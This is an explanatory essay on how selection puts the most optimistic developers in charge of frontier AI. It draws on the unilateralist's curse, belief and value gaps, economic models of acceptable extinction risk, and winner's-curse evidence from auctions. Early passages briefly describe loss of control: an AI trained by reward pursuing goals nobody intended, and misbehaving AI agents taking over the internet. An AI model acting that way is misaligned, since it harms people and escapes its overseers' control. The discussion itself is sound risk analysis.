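# Selection of optimists and the unilateralist's curse in frontier AI development

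## What the argument says and the ideas it rests on

Selection of optimists is the tendency for people who think a venture is safe to be over-represented among those who undertake it. In artificial intelligence, the idea concerns the few companies that build the most capable systems. People disagree widely about how likely such systems are to cause a catastrophe. If those who think it least likely are the ones who build, and if one builder can expose everyone to the danger, then the lowest estimate may determine how much risk the world runs. The argument does not depend on anyone being greedy or malicious. It descends from the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to have overestimated the item's value, and from the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the latter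 as the tendency for an act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can take it.

In a hypothetical case, five companies can each train an AI model far more powerful than any before it. All five leaders mean well, and they agree that the model could cure diseases and make the world much richer, and that these benefits would justify up to a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. They differ only in their estimates of that chance, which are 2, 5, 8, 15 and 30 percent. Four companies decline, but the one with the lowest estimate goes ahead, so everyone is still exposed to the risk. If the true figure is near the average of the five estimates, 12 percent, the world faces about four times the risk that any of the leaders was willing to accept.

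"Optimist" here means only someone whose estimate of catastrophic risk is low compared with other people's. The word does not imply a mistake.

### Who builds, and who bears the harm

A frontier AI developer is a company training the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Few companies qualify, and the group changes over time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which tracks how much computing power AI companies use, lists five as the largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades safety practices, covers nine. It adds Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China and Mistral from France, and lists Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as xAI. It is debatable whether the smaller firms on the longer list are frontier developers.

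Catastrophe means harm on the scale of a civilisation, up to human extinction. The best-known route to it is loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, which leaves them largely ignorant of why a system behaves as it does. A system far cleverer than its makers might have goals that nobody intended. It could harm people without being hostile to them, for instance by consuming resources they need while pursuing those goals.

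Serious damage can fall short of a disaster on the scale of a civilisation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This would be dreadful but still well below that scale. Such distinctions matter when people compare percentage estimates of the risk, because one person may mean extinction and another any disaster on the scale of a civilisation.

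Nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would hurt has no part in the decision to risk it. Economists call harm that falls on people outside a decision an externality, and factory smoke is the usual example. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, describes catastrophic AI risk as reaching every actor regardless of who develops the technology first. Developers are therefore exposed too, whereas a factory owner can live away from the smoke. But they are a tiny fraction of the roughly eight billion people at risk.

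A rational company may count only a small part of the loss from an AI disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI, knowing that a disaster would permanently end the profits of both. The firms weigh only those lost profits, not deaths or ruined economies. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they counted some of the social loss. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar complaint when he left the industry in September 2026. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported him as saying that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Amodei himself writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

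The selection of optimists matters to people outside AI development because developers' mistakes can harm them too. Mountaineers probably also think mountains are safer than other people think they are, but when they are wrong, they mostly harm themselves.

### The four premises

The argument breaks into four claims, each of which could be false while the others are true.

1. Estimates of catastrophic risk differ, and part of the difference is error.
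2. People with lower estimates are likelier to build.
3. One builder is enough to impose the risk on everyone, or at least to set the speed at which the others move.
4. Builders do not allow for the fact that their own optimism helps to explain why they, and not others, are building.

**Estimates and errors.** An estimate is a best guess at a quantity whose true value the guesser doesn't know. A one-off event such as an AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so there is no true percentage to look up afterwards. In place of a true value, we can use the probability that someone with all the available evidence and no reasoning errors would give.

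If five people lift a suitcase and guess its weight, some will guess too high and some too low. These misses are random errors, and with enough guessers they roughly cancel. But if all five have just put down something much heavier, the suitcase will feel light to all of them and their guesses will all be too low. A consistent error like this is a bias, and averaging does not remove a bias that everybody shares. Correlation is the degree to which the guessers' errors go together. Researchers who read the same papers and work in the same buildings will tend to be wrong about the same things.

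Selection can bias the result even when no individual is biased. If the five guesses are independent, and each is as likely to fall below the true weight as above it, the chance that none falls below it is one in 32, so the lowest guess is too low 31 times in 32. Bostrom and colleagues likewise assume that errors are random and symmetric, and that every agent cares only about the common good. The group still acts too often, because the most favourable estimate decides whether it acts.

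Correlated errors weaken this effect. Five people who share exactly the same error are equivalent to one guesser, so the lowest guess is no worse than the rest. But the shared error may be large, and the five could not discover it by comparing their guesses.

Estimates of AI risk can be wrong, since there are no past superintelligences to count. In a 2023 review that Rendall and colleagues quote, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the fair point that a rough estimate can miss in either direction, so the roughness of the numbers is no reason to think they are too high.

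**Who chooses to build.** The same essay states the second premise most bluntly, claiming that people who really understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies". That is too strong, since the essay also quotes Sam Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" shortly before he co-founded OpenAI. But the premise requires only that people with high estimates of the risk tend not to start AI companies. Some will build anyway, perhaps because they think someone else would do it regardless. Musk has given roughly this reason for entering the race.

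This selection probably happens twice. A company that can train a frontier model must decide whether to train a particular one, and companies with lower estimates of the risk are more likely to go ahead, as in the invented case. Years earlier, somebody had to decide to found the company, raise the money and hire the staff. Bostrom and colleagues note in passing, when discussing who should get a vote on a risky initiative, that some agents lack the capacity to act only because they judged the act a bad idea and never developed the means. A poll of the companies able to build frontier AI would therefore miss many of the people who thought that nobody should build it.

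**Whether one is enough.** This premise has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form a single company's model, if it escapes control, harms everyone, whatever the other companies did. Fudenberg and Koh write that form into their model as an assumption. They measure danger by the distance

D = max(A₁, A₂) − X

where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities and X is the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle. Only the larger of the two capabilities counts. A firm that stops dead does nothing to reduce D while its rival is ahead of it.

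In the weak form of the argument, the hasty company need not cause the disaster itself. It sets a speed that the others match for fear of losing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. The companies' pledges reflect the same worry. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases making a pause conditional on what competitors do. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support. Yet the step Anthropic took by itself was to admit outside evaluators, while the common speed limits in Amodei's plan require coordination across the industry and then among governments.

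All this fits the premise, but it also fits ordinary commercial rivalry, and it does not show that the most *optimistic* company sets the pace. Mistral fits the premise poorly. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that its leadership consistently plays down frontier risk and sometimes dismisses it, yet Mistral is not among Epoch AI's five largest developers. A company with a low estimate of the risk still needs enough chips to set the pace.

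**Whether developers adjust their estimates.** Suppose the company with the 2 percent estimate learns what the other four believe. It may have seen something they missed, or its guess may just have come out low. If it weighted all five estimates equally, it would arrive at 12 percent and stop. To go ahead, it would have to give its own estimate at least 92 percent of the weight, which it may have grounds to do. The argument assumes that real developers mostly don't make this comparison, or make it and find a reason to discount everyone else's estimates.

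*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes developers who each believe their rivals' safety practices are worse than their own, and who each conclude that the safest course is to build advanced AI first. A developer who reasons this way has no reason to slow down when a rival is alarmed about AI, and may have a reason to speed up.

### If a premise fails

If all four hold, even sincere developers will expose the world to more risk than they would accept if they pooled what they know. This conclusion describes a tendency and includes no figure for the risk. It would apply even to a technology whose true risk was quite small, so long as the risk still outweighed the benefits.

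If the estimates instead differ only because builders know things that outsiders do not, selection picks out the best-informed people, which is desirable. If builders are no more optimistic than anyone else, the selection argument is much weaker, but the externality and the race remain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can race into danger even when they agree about the hazard. If a law or a shortage of chips lets others stop a builder, the decision depends on someone else's estimate, which is not necessarily an improvement. When any one party can block a project, the most pessimistic estimate decides, and Bostrom and colleagues treat the resulting excess caution as the same problem in reverse. If builders correct for their own optimism, the excess development can disappear even if the rest of the argument is true.

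### Optimism about safety and optimism about capability

Much confusion comes from using "optimism" for two different beliefs. Capability optimism is the expectation that AI will become powerful soon, and safety optimism is a low estimate of catastrophic risk. Amodei is very optimistic about capabilities. He says AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and has already begun to speed up its own development. He gives that acceleration as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down. The opposite combination, optimism about safety but not capabilities, is also common. Someone who thinks AI will soon stall has little reason to fear that it will end civilisation, and little reason to found an AI company.

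This complicates the second premise. Hardly anyone spends billions of dollars on a technology they expect to disappoint, so builders are surely selected for optimism about capabilities. But believing that AI will be immensely powerful is also the first step towards believing that it could be immensely dangerous. Builders might therefore be more worried than the general public but less worried than others who share their view of how powerful AI will become, and the argument depends on the second comparison.

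The most optimistic developer may still be right. In the invented case, the true risk could be 1 percent, in which case the four cautious companies were mistaken and deferring to them would have deprived the world of the cures. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now recognise as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have thought it wrong. They suspect that such successes are easier to remember than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog post written in reply, takes a more favourable view of the mavericks. Selection makes it more likely that the person who acts has underestimated the harm, but whether a particular developer has done so depends on what that developer knows.

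## Belief gaps and value gaps in how much risk a developer accepts

The five company leaders in the earlier example wanted the same things and differed only in their estimates. Real developers may differ from the rest of society in both what they want and what they estimate. A company might build a dangerous system because it thinks the danger is small, or it might agree with its critics about the danger and build anyway because it has less to lose than everyone else. A belief gap is the part of a difference in accepted risk that comes from different estimates of the risk, and a value gap is the part that comes from different stakes, preferences or concern for others. The selection of optimists works through belief gaps, so its importance depends on how much of developers' conduct those gaps explain.

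### The highest acceptable risk

Let p be the probability that building an AI system causes a catastrophe, B the benefit if it doesn't, and L the loss if it does, both compared with not building. Building is worthwhile if

(1 − p)B > pL

The expected benefit equals the expected loss when p = B/(B + L), so this is the highest acceptable risk. It depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit. The five leaders accepted a risk of up to 3 percent, so they must have thought a catastrophe about 32 times as bad as success was good.

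Suppose that for society the benefit B is 1 and the loss L is 9. The highest acceptable risk is then 10 percent. If society's best estimate of the risk is 20 percent, nobody should build, because the expected loss of 1.8 exceeds the expected benefit of 0.8.

One developer agrees that the risk is 20 percent but gets the whole benefit and bears only a tenth of the loss. Its limit, the highest risk it accepts, is 1/1.9, or about 53 percent, so it builds because of a value gap alone. If it also received only a tenth of the benefit, its limit would return to 10 percent and it would not build.

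Another developer counts the whole loss, so it has the same 10 percent risk limit as society, but it estimates the risk at 5 percent. Because of this pure belief gap, it also builds, and it sincerely expects to do the world good.

When a developer has both gaps, their effects on the odds multiply. The rule is equivalent to building whenever the odds of catastrophe, p/(1 − p), are less than B/L. Society estimates the risk at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and its limit is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, so the odds are 2.25 times the limit. Consider a developer that bears half the loss and estimates the risk at 15 percent. Bearing half the loss doubles the odds it will accept, and its lower estimate divides the odds it perceives by about 1.4. Neither gap alone would be enough to make it build, but their combined factor of 2.8 exceeds 2.25, so it builds. Because the decision depends on both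 gaps, neither can be singled out as the real cause.

Developers can also disagree with society about B, which is a factual question separate from the level of risk. Someone who expects AI to cure most major diseases, as Amodei does, will accept more risk than someone with the same values who expects only better office software.

### Telling the gaps apart

An outsider who watches these developers build learns only that each one's estimate of the risk is below its own limit, not how high either is. Economists have long faced the same problem. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people like fairness. Manski imagines six kinds of proposer, combining two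 sets of preferences, selfish and fair-minded, with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would refuse. Four of the six offer exactly half, including two selfish ones who do so because they expect the other player to refuse a lower offer.

Manski recommends asking people for their probabilities. Several AI developers have given theirs, but they have reasons to understate or overstate the risk in public, since a low estimate reassures customers and a high one makes the product sound powerful.

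Knowing whether a developer would still build if it bore the whole loss would help distinguish a value gap from a belief gap. The developer with the value gap, which agrees that the risk is 20 percent, would stop, while the one that believes the risk is 5 percent would carry on. However, a developer loses nothing by giving a false answer to a hypothetical question, so it is better to find people who actually bear the loss.

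*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) suggests that the people who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crisis did not foresee the crash, contrary to the common view that they knew it was coming and carried on because others would bear the losses. The study used public records to trace the homes they bought for themselves, where the losses would be their own. It took mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and compared them with stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and lawyers who did not specialise in property. Between 2004 and 2006 the mortgage managers increased their exposure to housing, mostly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. Their homes performed significantly worse than those of the other two groups.

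Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) calls the premise of this test "somewhat flimsy", because known pessimists about the housing market bought mansions too. People do buy houses to live in, but the comparison groups partly answer the objection, since analysts and lawyers presumably like big houses as well. However, Cheng and colleagues could not see each household's full finances, so they could not rule out that some managers had protected themselves by betting against housing shares. The study is good evidence that these managers, as a group, did not foresee the crash, but it leaves open whether a careful person with the same information would have.

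Nobody can run the same test for human extinction, because developers would die with everyone else, but no contract can make them bear the loss of everyone else's lives.

Another way to tell a belief gap from a value gap is to see how developers respond to new evidence. If safety tests double everyone's risk estimate, the developer that estimated 5 percent reaches its limit of 10 percent and no longer has a reason to build. The developer with the value gap goes from 20 percent to 40, still below its limit of 53, and continues. But a developer that disbelieves the tests also continues, so it can be mistaken for one that cares less about the risk.

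Comparing people with equal stakes avoids some of this difficulty. If two founders hold the same number of shares and only the more worried one resigns, their beliefs probably explain the difference. Even then, one may care more about strangers than the other.

### How much risk the economic models allow

Society's 10 percent limit was invented, but economists have tried to work out a realistic one. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs faster economic growth against human extinction. His formula for a one-off gamble is the same as the rule above, with different symbols. The loss is all the wellbeing people would have had without AI, and the benefit is the extra wellbeing they get if AI goes well.

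The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, but if γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling. Jones fits the curve to standard American estimates of the value of a life, which make a year of life worth about six years' consumption. With γ at 2, the average American is already six sevenths of the way to the ceiling, so even unlimited wealth could add only a sixth to the value of a year of life.

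The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting. He assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people would die each year.

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 percent a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| The same, with the death rate halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
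| The same, with the death rate halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |
| Unlimited consumption, more weight on the future | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| The same, with the death rate halved | 99% | 91% | 91% |

Longer lives make such a difference because the ceiling does not apply to them. The years of life that medicine adds can directly offset the years lost to extinction. Putting more weight on the future, which economists call discounting it less, lowers the limit if AI brings only wealth, because there is more to lose. If AI also extends lives, all future generations gain from that too, and the limit rises above 90 percent. People who care equally about humanity can therefore have limits anywhere from about 1 percent to over 90 percent, so a wide value gap need not come from selfishness.

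Beliefs matter just as much in Jones's model of an AI that runs year after year. The AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. With γ at 1, it is best to run it for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and humanity has faced a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. But if the yearly risk is 2 percent, it is best not to start, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Starting makes sense only if the ratio of growth to risk is higher than the value of a year of life, which is six years' consumption. The ratio is ten at a yearly risk of 1 percent and five at 2 percent. Jones says that both risk figures are made up, but in this model people who disagree by one percentage point about the yearly risk can disagree about whether to run the AI at all.

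Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much stricter limits than Jones. With AI-driven growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45 percent if γ is 1, 0.28 percent if γ is 1.5, and about one in 87,000 if γ is 2. Much of the difference from Jones comes from where each utility curve places present-day life. At γ = 2, Growiec and Prettner's formula puts people today almost at maximum utility, so AI can add very little.

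Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the other extreme and counts only the life expectancy of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let medicine keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. On those figures, launching it raises average life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. This simple version leaves out future generations and the option of waiting until the technology is safer. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting, a delay of some years is often best. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, objects that people's real preferences may not match the calculation, and that imposing it on them would be paternalism. But a developer who accepts the calculation could think catastrophe more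 likely than not and still want to build superintelligence.

None of these limits applies to a selfish developer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, based on the $10 million that American policymakers typically assign to a life. For some 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. For a chief executive who counts only their own life, it is still $100,000, which is trivial compared with the profits.

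However, Jones's earlier paper also gives the rich a reason for caution, because richer people would pay more to stay alive and gain less from further wealth. A billionaire who cares only about comfort therefore has little reason to gamble with extinction. If rich developers nonetheless accept more risk than other people, they must either think the risk is lower or want something they can't already buy, such as a place in history or a much longer life.

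Fear of rivals can also widen the value gap. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) assumes that waiting makes superintelligence safer but leaves the world exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war. The best time to launch is when the odds of disaster equal the yearly background risk divided by the yearly rate at which the technology gets safer. If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and humanity faces a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from other causes, it should launch once the risk is down to about 1 percent. A government that fears a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at about 9 percent. Safety research can then backfire, because a technique that cuts the risk from 12 to 6 percent would prompt the government to launch when humanity would do better to wait.

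Growiec and Prettner suggest, based on public appearances and careers, that the heads of frontier AI companies have "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". They may be right, but Manski's problem applies here too. Someone who spends a career building AI may have little aversion to extinction or may just think it unlikely, and the career fits both explanations equally well.

### When people believe what suits them

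Values can also shape beliefs, because people often believe what they would like to be true. If developers think AI is safe because they gain from building it, the belief gap may result from a value gap, and better incentives would close both.

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) treats optimism as a trade-off that people make without noticing. Looking forward to a good future is pleasant, but optimism also leads people to make worse decisions. When their beliefs are close to the truth, this harm is tiny. Suppose that overestimating your chances by one, two or three points loses you 1, 4 or 9 units through bad decisions, while each point brings 4 units of pleasure. Two points of optimism is best, and one is still better than none. We should therefore expect people to judge more accurately when mistakes would harm them more. A developer who bears a tenth of the loss from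 a catastrophe loses little by misjudging the risk, and making that developer bear more should improve its estimate as well as its incentives.

Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model the bias grows with the stakes, and it persists even when it is expensive. Mayraz's earlier version of the paper (2008) gives the simplest formula:

log odds believed = log odds on the evidence + ψ × (difference in payoff)

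Here ψ measures how prone someone is to wishful thinking. Suppose the evidence supports a 20 percent risk, or odds of 4 to 1 that all goes well. A developer committed to building who bears the whole loss gets 1 if all goes well and −9 if it doesn't, a difference of 10. With ψ at 0.156, an invented value, that developer believes the odds are 19 to 1, which is a 5 percent risk. For a developer who bears a tenth of the loss, the difference is 1.9 and the estimated risk falls only to 16 percent. Making the second developer bear the whole loss would lower the highest risk it would accept from 53 percent to 10, but it would also lower its estimate from 16 percent to 5, so it would still build. If Mayraz is right, liability may do less than its supporters hope. He uses the same reasoning to explain why harsher punishments deter crime less than a higher chance of getting caught.

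In the 2011 version, the bias comes from stakes that people already have. Mayraz cites a 1968 experiment by Knox and Inkster, in which gamblers at a racetrack became more confident in their horse once they had committed to the bet. Founding a company is a larger commitment and could have the same effect, so developers' optimism might be a result of building AI rather than their reason for doing it. But members of the public would also die in an AI catastrophe, which gives them their own reasons for wishful thinking. Developers should be more biased than the public only to the extent that they have a larger stake in success.

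The evidence that wishes affect beliefs is strong. In an experiment by Klein and Kunda, which Mayraz describes, people rated a trivia player's ability considerably higher if they expected to have that player on their own team. Caballero and López-Pérez (2020), in *Economic Models of Optimism*, describe a closer parallel, in which Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same documents from a real traffic-accident case. The plaintiff wanted $100,000, and each person predicted the judge's award before the pair negotiated a settlement. Some pairs learned which sides they were on before reading the documents. Others learned only after reading and predicting, and they agreed more closely about the award and settled faster and more often. Because everyone had the same information, the difference came from knowing their side when they read it.

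Caballero and López-Pérez conclude that the more specific predictions of models like Brunnermeier and Parker's have mixed support at best. People are sometimes surprisingly accurate when they have strong reasons to fool themselves, and sometimes too pessimistic. But high personal stakes evidently do not guarantee accuracy. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder, underestimate their risk and refuse testing, even though the result matters for decisions such as when to retire.

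So incentives probably cause part of the belief gap, but they can't account for all of it. Academics with no shares in an AI company disagree widely about the risk, and honest disagreement is enough for selection to put the more optimistic people in charge. Someone who has come to believe through wishful thinking that the risk is 5 percent still believes it and will act on it. In Mayraz's model, raising the stakes strengthens that belief.

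Researchers could measure how much each process contributes by recording people's risk estimates before they join or found an AI company and again some years later. If the estimates were already low, selection is contributing. If they fall afterwards, the job is probably changing people's minds, although people may also have learned something reassuring. Replacing an optimistic founder with a more worried one would help if the cause is selection, but might achieve little if the cause is the job, because the newcomer would acquire the same stake in believing that the technology is safe.

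## The winner's curse and why those who act tend to overestimate

Auctions are the clearest case of selection producing overestimates without wishful thinking. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much that is. An offshore tract, for example, holds the same oil whichever company drills it, so companies base their bids on their geologists' estimates. If every company bids in line with its estimate, the company with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high.

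### How far the highest estimate overshoots

Suppose a tract is worth $100 million, and each company's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $20 million. About two thirds of estimates will then fall within $20 million of the true value.

| Companies | Average error of the highest estimate, in standard deviations | Average highest estimate |
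|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | $111 million |
| 5 | 1.16 | $123 million |
| 10 | 1.54 | $131 million |

No company here is biased, and the estimates still average $100 million. The error in the highest estimate grows slowly as more companies join, rising by only a third from five companies to ten.

Correlated errors weaken the effect, as with the guesses about the suitcase. If ρ is the correlation between the companies' errors, the highest estimate exceeds the average estimate by the table's figure times √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the gap.

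The winner of a common-value auction almost unavoidably overestimates the item's value, but can avoid a loss by allowing for this when bidding. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, complains that many economists use "winner's curse" for the overestimate itself, even when bidders fully allow for it. Kagel keeps the term for bidders who fail to allow for it and so earn too little or lose money.

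### Bid shading

Bidders can protect themselves by bid shading, which means valuing the item on the assumption that they have won. A bid matters only if it wins, so a bidder should estimate what the item is worth if everyone else valued it less.

In a laboratory design that Kagel developed with Levin, the correction is exact. The experimenters pick the item's value at random from a wide range and give each bidder a private estimate. Suppose that estimate may be up to $12 too high or too low, with every error equally likely. If x is the highest of n estimates, the item is worth on average

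x − 12 × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

A bidder with an estimate of $100 should therefore value the item at $92.80 against three rivals and at $91 against six. A bidder who bid that much would only break even, so making a profit requires bidding less. The correction grows with the number of rivals, although many people's instinct is to bid more when there are more rivals.

### The evidence from oil leases

Three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, first described the winner's curse in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their task was to avoid a repeat of a sale in which the company had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. They argued that oil companies had earned surprisingly low returns on offshore leases from the American government because winning bidders ignored the fact that the highest bid is often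 based on an overestimate. Even if a company's estimates are right on average across all the tracts it bids on, they will tend to be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later mathematical treatment, supports their hypothesis and extends it well beyond oil.

Many economists were sceptical, because the theory implied that professional bidders kept repeating an expensive mistake. Oil companies also had a motive to publicise the curse, since rivals who believed in it would bid less. Kagel describes a later study in which Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that average profits in early lease sales were negative on tracts with seven or more bidders. The curse predicts such losses, but they preferred the explanation that companies may have lowered their bids by the right amount for the number of rivals they expected and then faced more, since most tracts attracted fewer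 than six bids.

Economists have also claimed to find the curse in book publishing, corporate takeovers and the market for baseball players, but Kagel thinks such claims are very hard to establish from field data. *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2003) shows that fear of the curse can also stop companies from bidding at all, so that some worthwhile sales never happen.

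### Does experience cure it?

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the item's true value. Thaler (1988) recommends auctioning a jar of coins to a class, and predicts that the average bid will be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it. Bazerman and Samuelson had run such auctions with business students at Boston University, using jars of coins or paper clips, each jar worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Kagel cautions that a few wildly inflated bids affected this result, and that the students had no chance to learn from their mistakes.

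Kagel and colleagues therefore ran long series of auctions in which bidders saw the results of each round before the next. The table compares winners' average profits with those theory predicts for bidders who shade correctly. The size of the possible errors varied, so each actual profit is comparable only with the prediction beside it.

| Bidders | Actual profit per auction | Predicted profit |
|---|---|---|
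| Inexperienced, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience, groups of 3 or 4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Some experience, groups of 6 or 7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
| Very experienced, groups of 4 | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| Very experienced, groups of 7 | $0.76 | $3.86 |

About 41 percent of the inexperienced bidders went bankrupt. Experience mostly ended the losses, but experienced bidders still earned only half the predicted profit in small groups and about a fifth in large ones. Bidders who had learned to cope with two or three rivals lost money again when they faced five or six, because they bid more aggressively when they should have bid less aggressively. Kagel infers that they had learned what works in a particular setting rather than the principle behind it. Professional bidders from the construction industry made the same mistake in the laboratory.

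Hansen and Lott suggested instead that reckless bidding might have been a rational gamble, because participants could not lose more than their starting cash. In the terms of the previous section, this would be a value gap rather than a belief gap. The evidence is mostly against this explanation. Almost all bidders had enough cash at stake to make reckless bids unprofitable, and Lind and Plott found similar results after nearly eliminating bankruptcies. Limited losses should also have made reckless bidding worst in small groups, but overbidding was worst in large ones.

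Information from other bidders helps correct overestimates. When Kagel and Levin announced the lowest private estimate to groups of six or seven bidders, the seller's revenue fell by $1.79 per auction, although theory predicted a rise of $1.78. The predicted rise depends on bidders having already lowered their bids to allow for the winner's curse, so that most would find the announcement reassuring. But the winners had been too optimistic, and hearing the most pessimistic estimate brought them closer to the truth.

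In another version, the price rose steadily and everyone could see when each rival dropped out. Beginners still tended to lose money, but less than with sealed bids. Bidders behaved as if they were averaging their own estimates with those of the people who had dropped out. For experienced bidders, this produced almost the same prices as the full theory predicted, without requiring them to understand the winner's curse.

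### From bids to choices

The same selection occurs without rival bidders when one person chooses between several options, because they tend to choose one they have overestimated. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that this can make rational people overoptimistic about their own plans if they have different priors, meaning their beliefs before seeing any evidence.

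Suppose Ann and Ben are each opening a restaurant and can choose between two streets. A restaurant on either street has a 50 percent chance of success. Ann puts the chances at 60 percent on the first street and 40 percent on the second, and Ben believes the reverse. Neither is optimistic about restaurants in general, since their estimates average 50 percent. But each chooses the street they overestimate, so each expects a 60 percent chance of success and gives the other's restaurant only 40 percent. If Ann's restaurant fails, she will be inclined to blame bad luck, because she thought the location was good. Ann may know that Ben disagrees, but because their priors differ, she can treat his view as a mistake rather than as evidence against her own.

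In *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova (2018) tested whether people correct for this kind of selection. In four studies, students and managers were overoptimistic about the options they chose. The tasks included estimating house prices, job candidates' scores and the amount of money in jars, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*. Participants' estimates were generally unbiased when they judged options separately, but they significantly overestimated the option they rated highest in a set.

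In one of the housing experiments, participants looked at listings of recently sold homes, picked the one they thought had sold for the most and estimated its price. Their estimates were too high compared with those people made for a single house assigned at random. In another experiment, people estimated prices before picking a house and still overestimated the one they later picked, so they could not have been inflating the estimate to justify their choice.

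The bias was larger when there were more options, when their values were more uncertain and when their true values were close together. The effect of close true values follows from the arithmetic. Suppose someone scores two options with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points, and picks the one with the higher score. If the options are equally good, the chosen one's score is 5.6 points too high on average. If one is really 30 points better, that advantage nearly always gives it the higher score, and the average overestimate is only 0.6 points. Choosing the option with the highest score is still sensible. In the Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, Feiler advises people to "pick the one that looks best, then curb your expectations for it".

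Making a decision can itself produce overconfidence, separately from selection. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) gave entrepreneurs an introduction to a possible business, such as a laundry additive, followed by four pieces of information written to favour neither accepting nor rejecting it. The entrepreneurs tended to read the neutral information as support for whichever way they were already leaning, so their confidence grew without good reason. This happened whether they ended up accepting or rejecting the business, while the winner's curse alone would not predict overconfidence in people who decide against a venture.

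### Learning only from what others built

People often judge a plan by how similar plans turned out, but they can usually see only the ones that somebody carried out. Selection neglect is the failure to allow for this. *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) shows how it can sustain overoptimism indefinitely.

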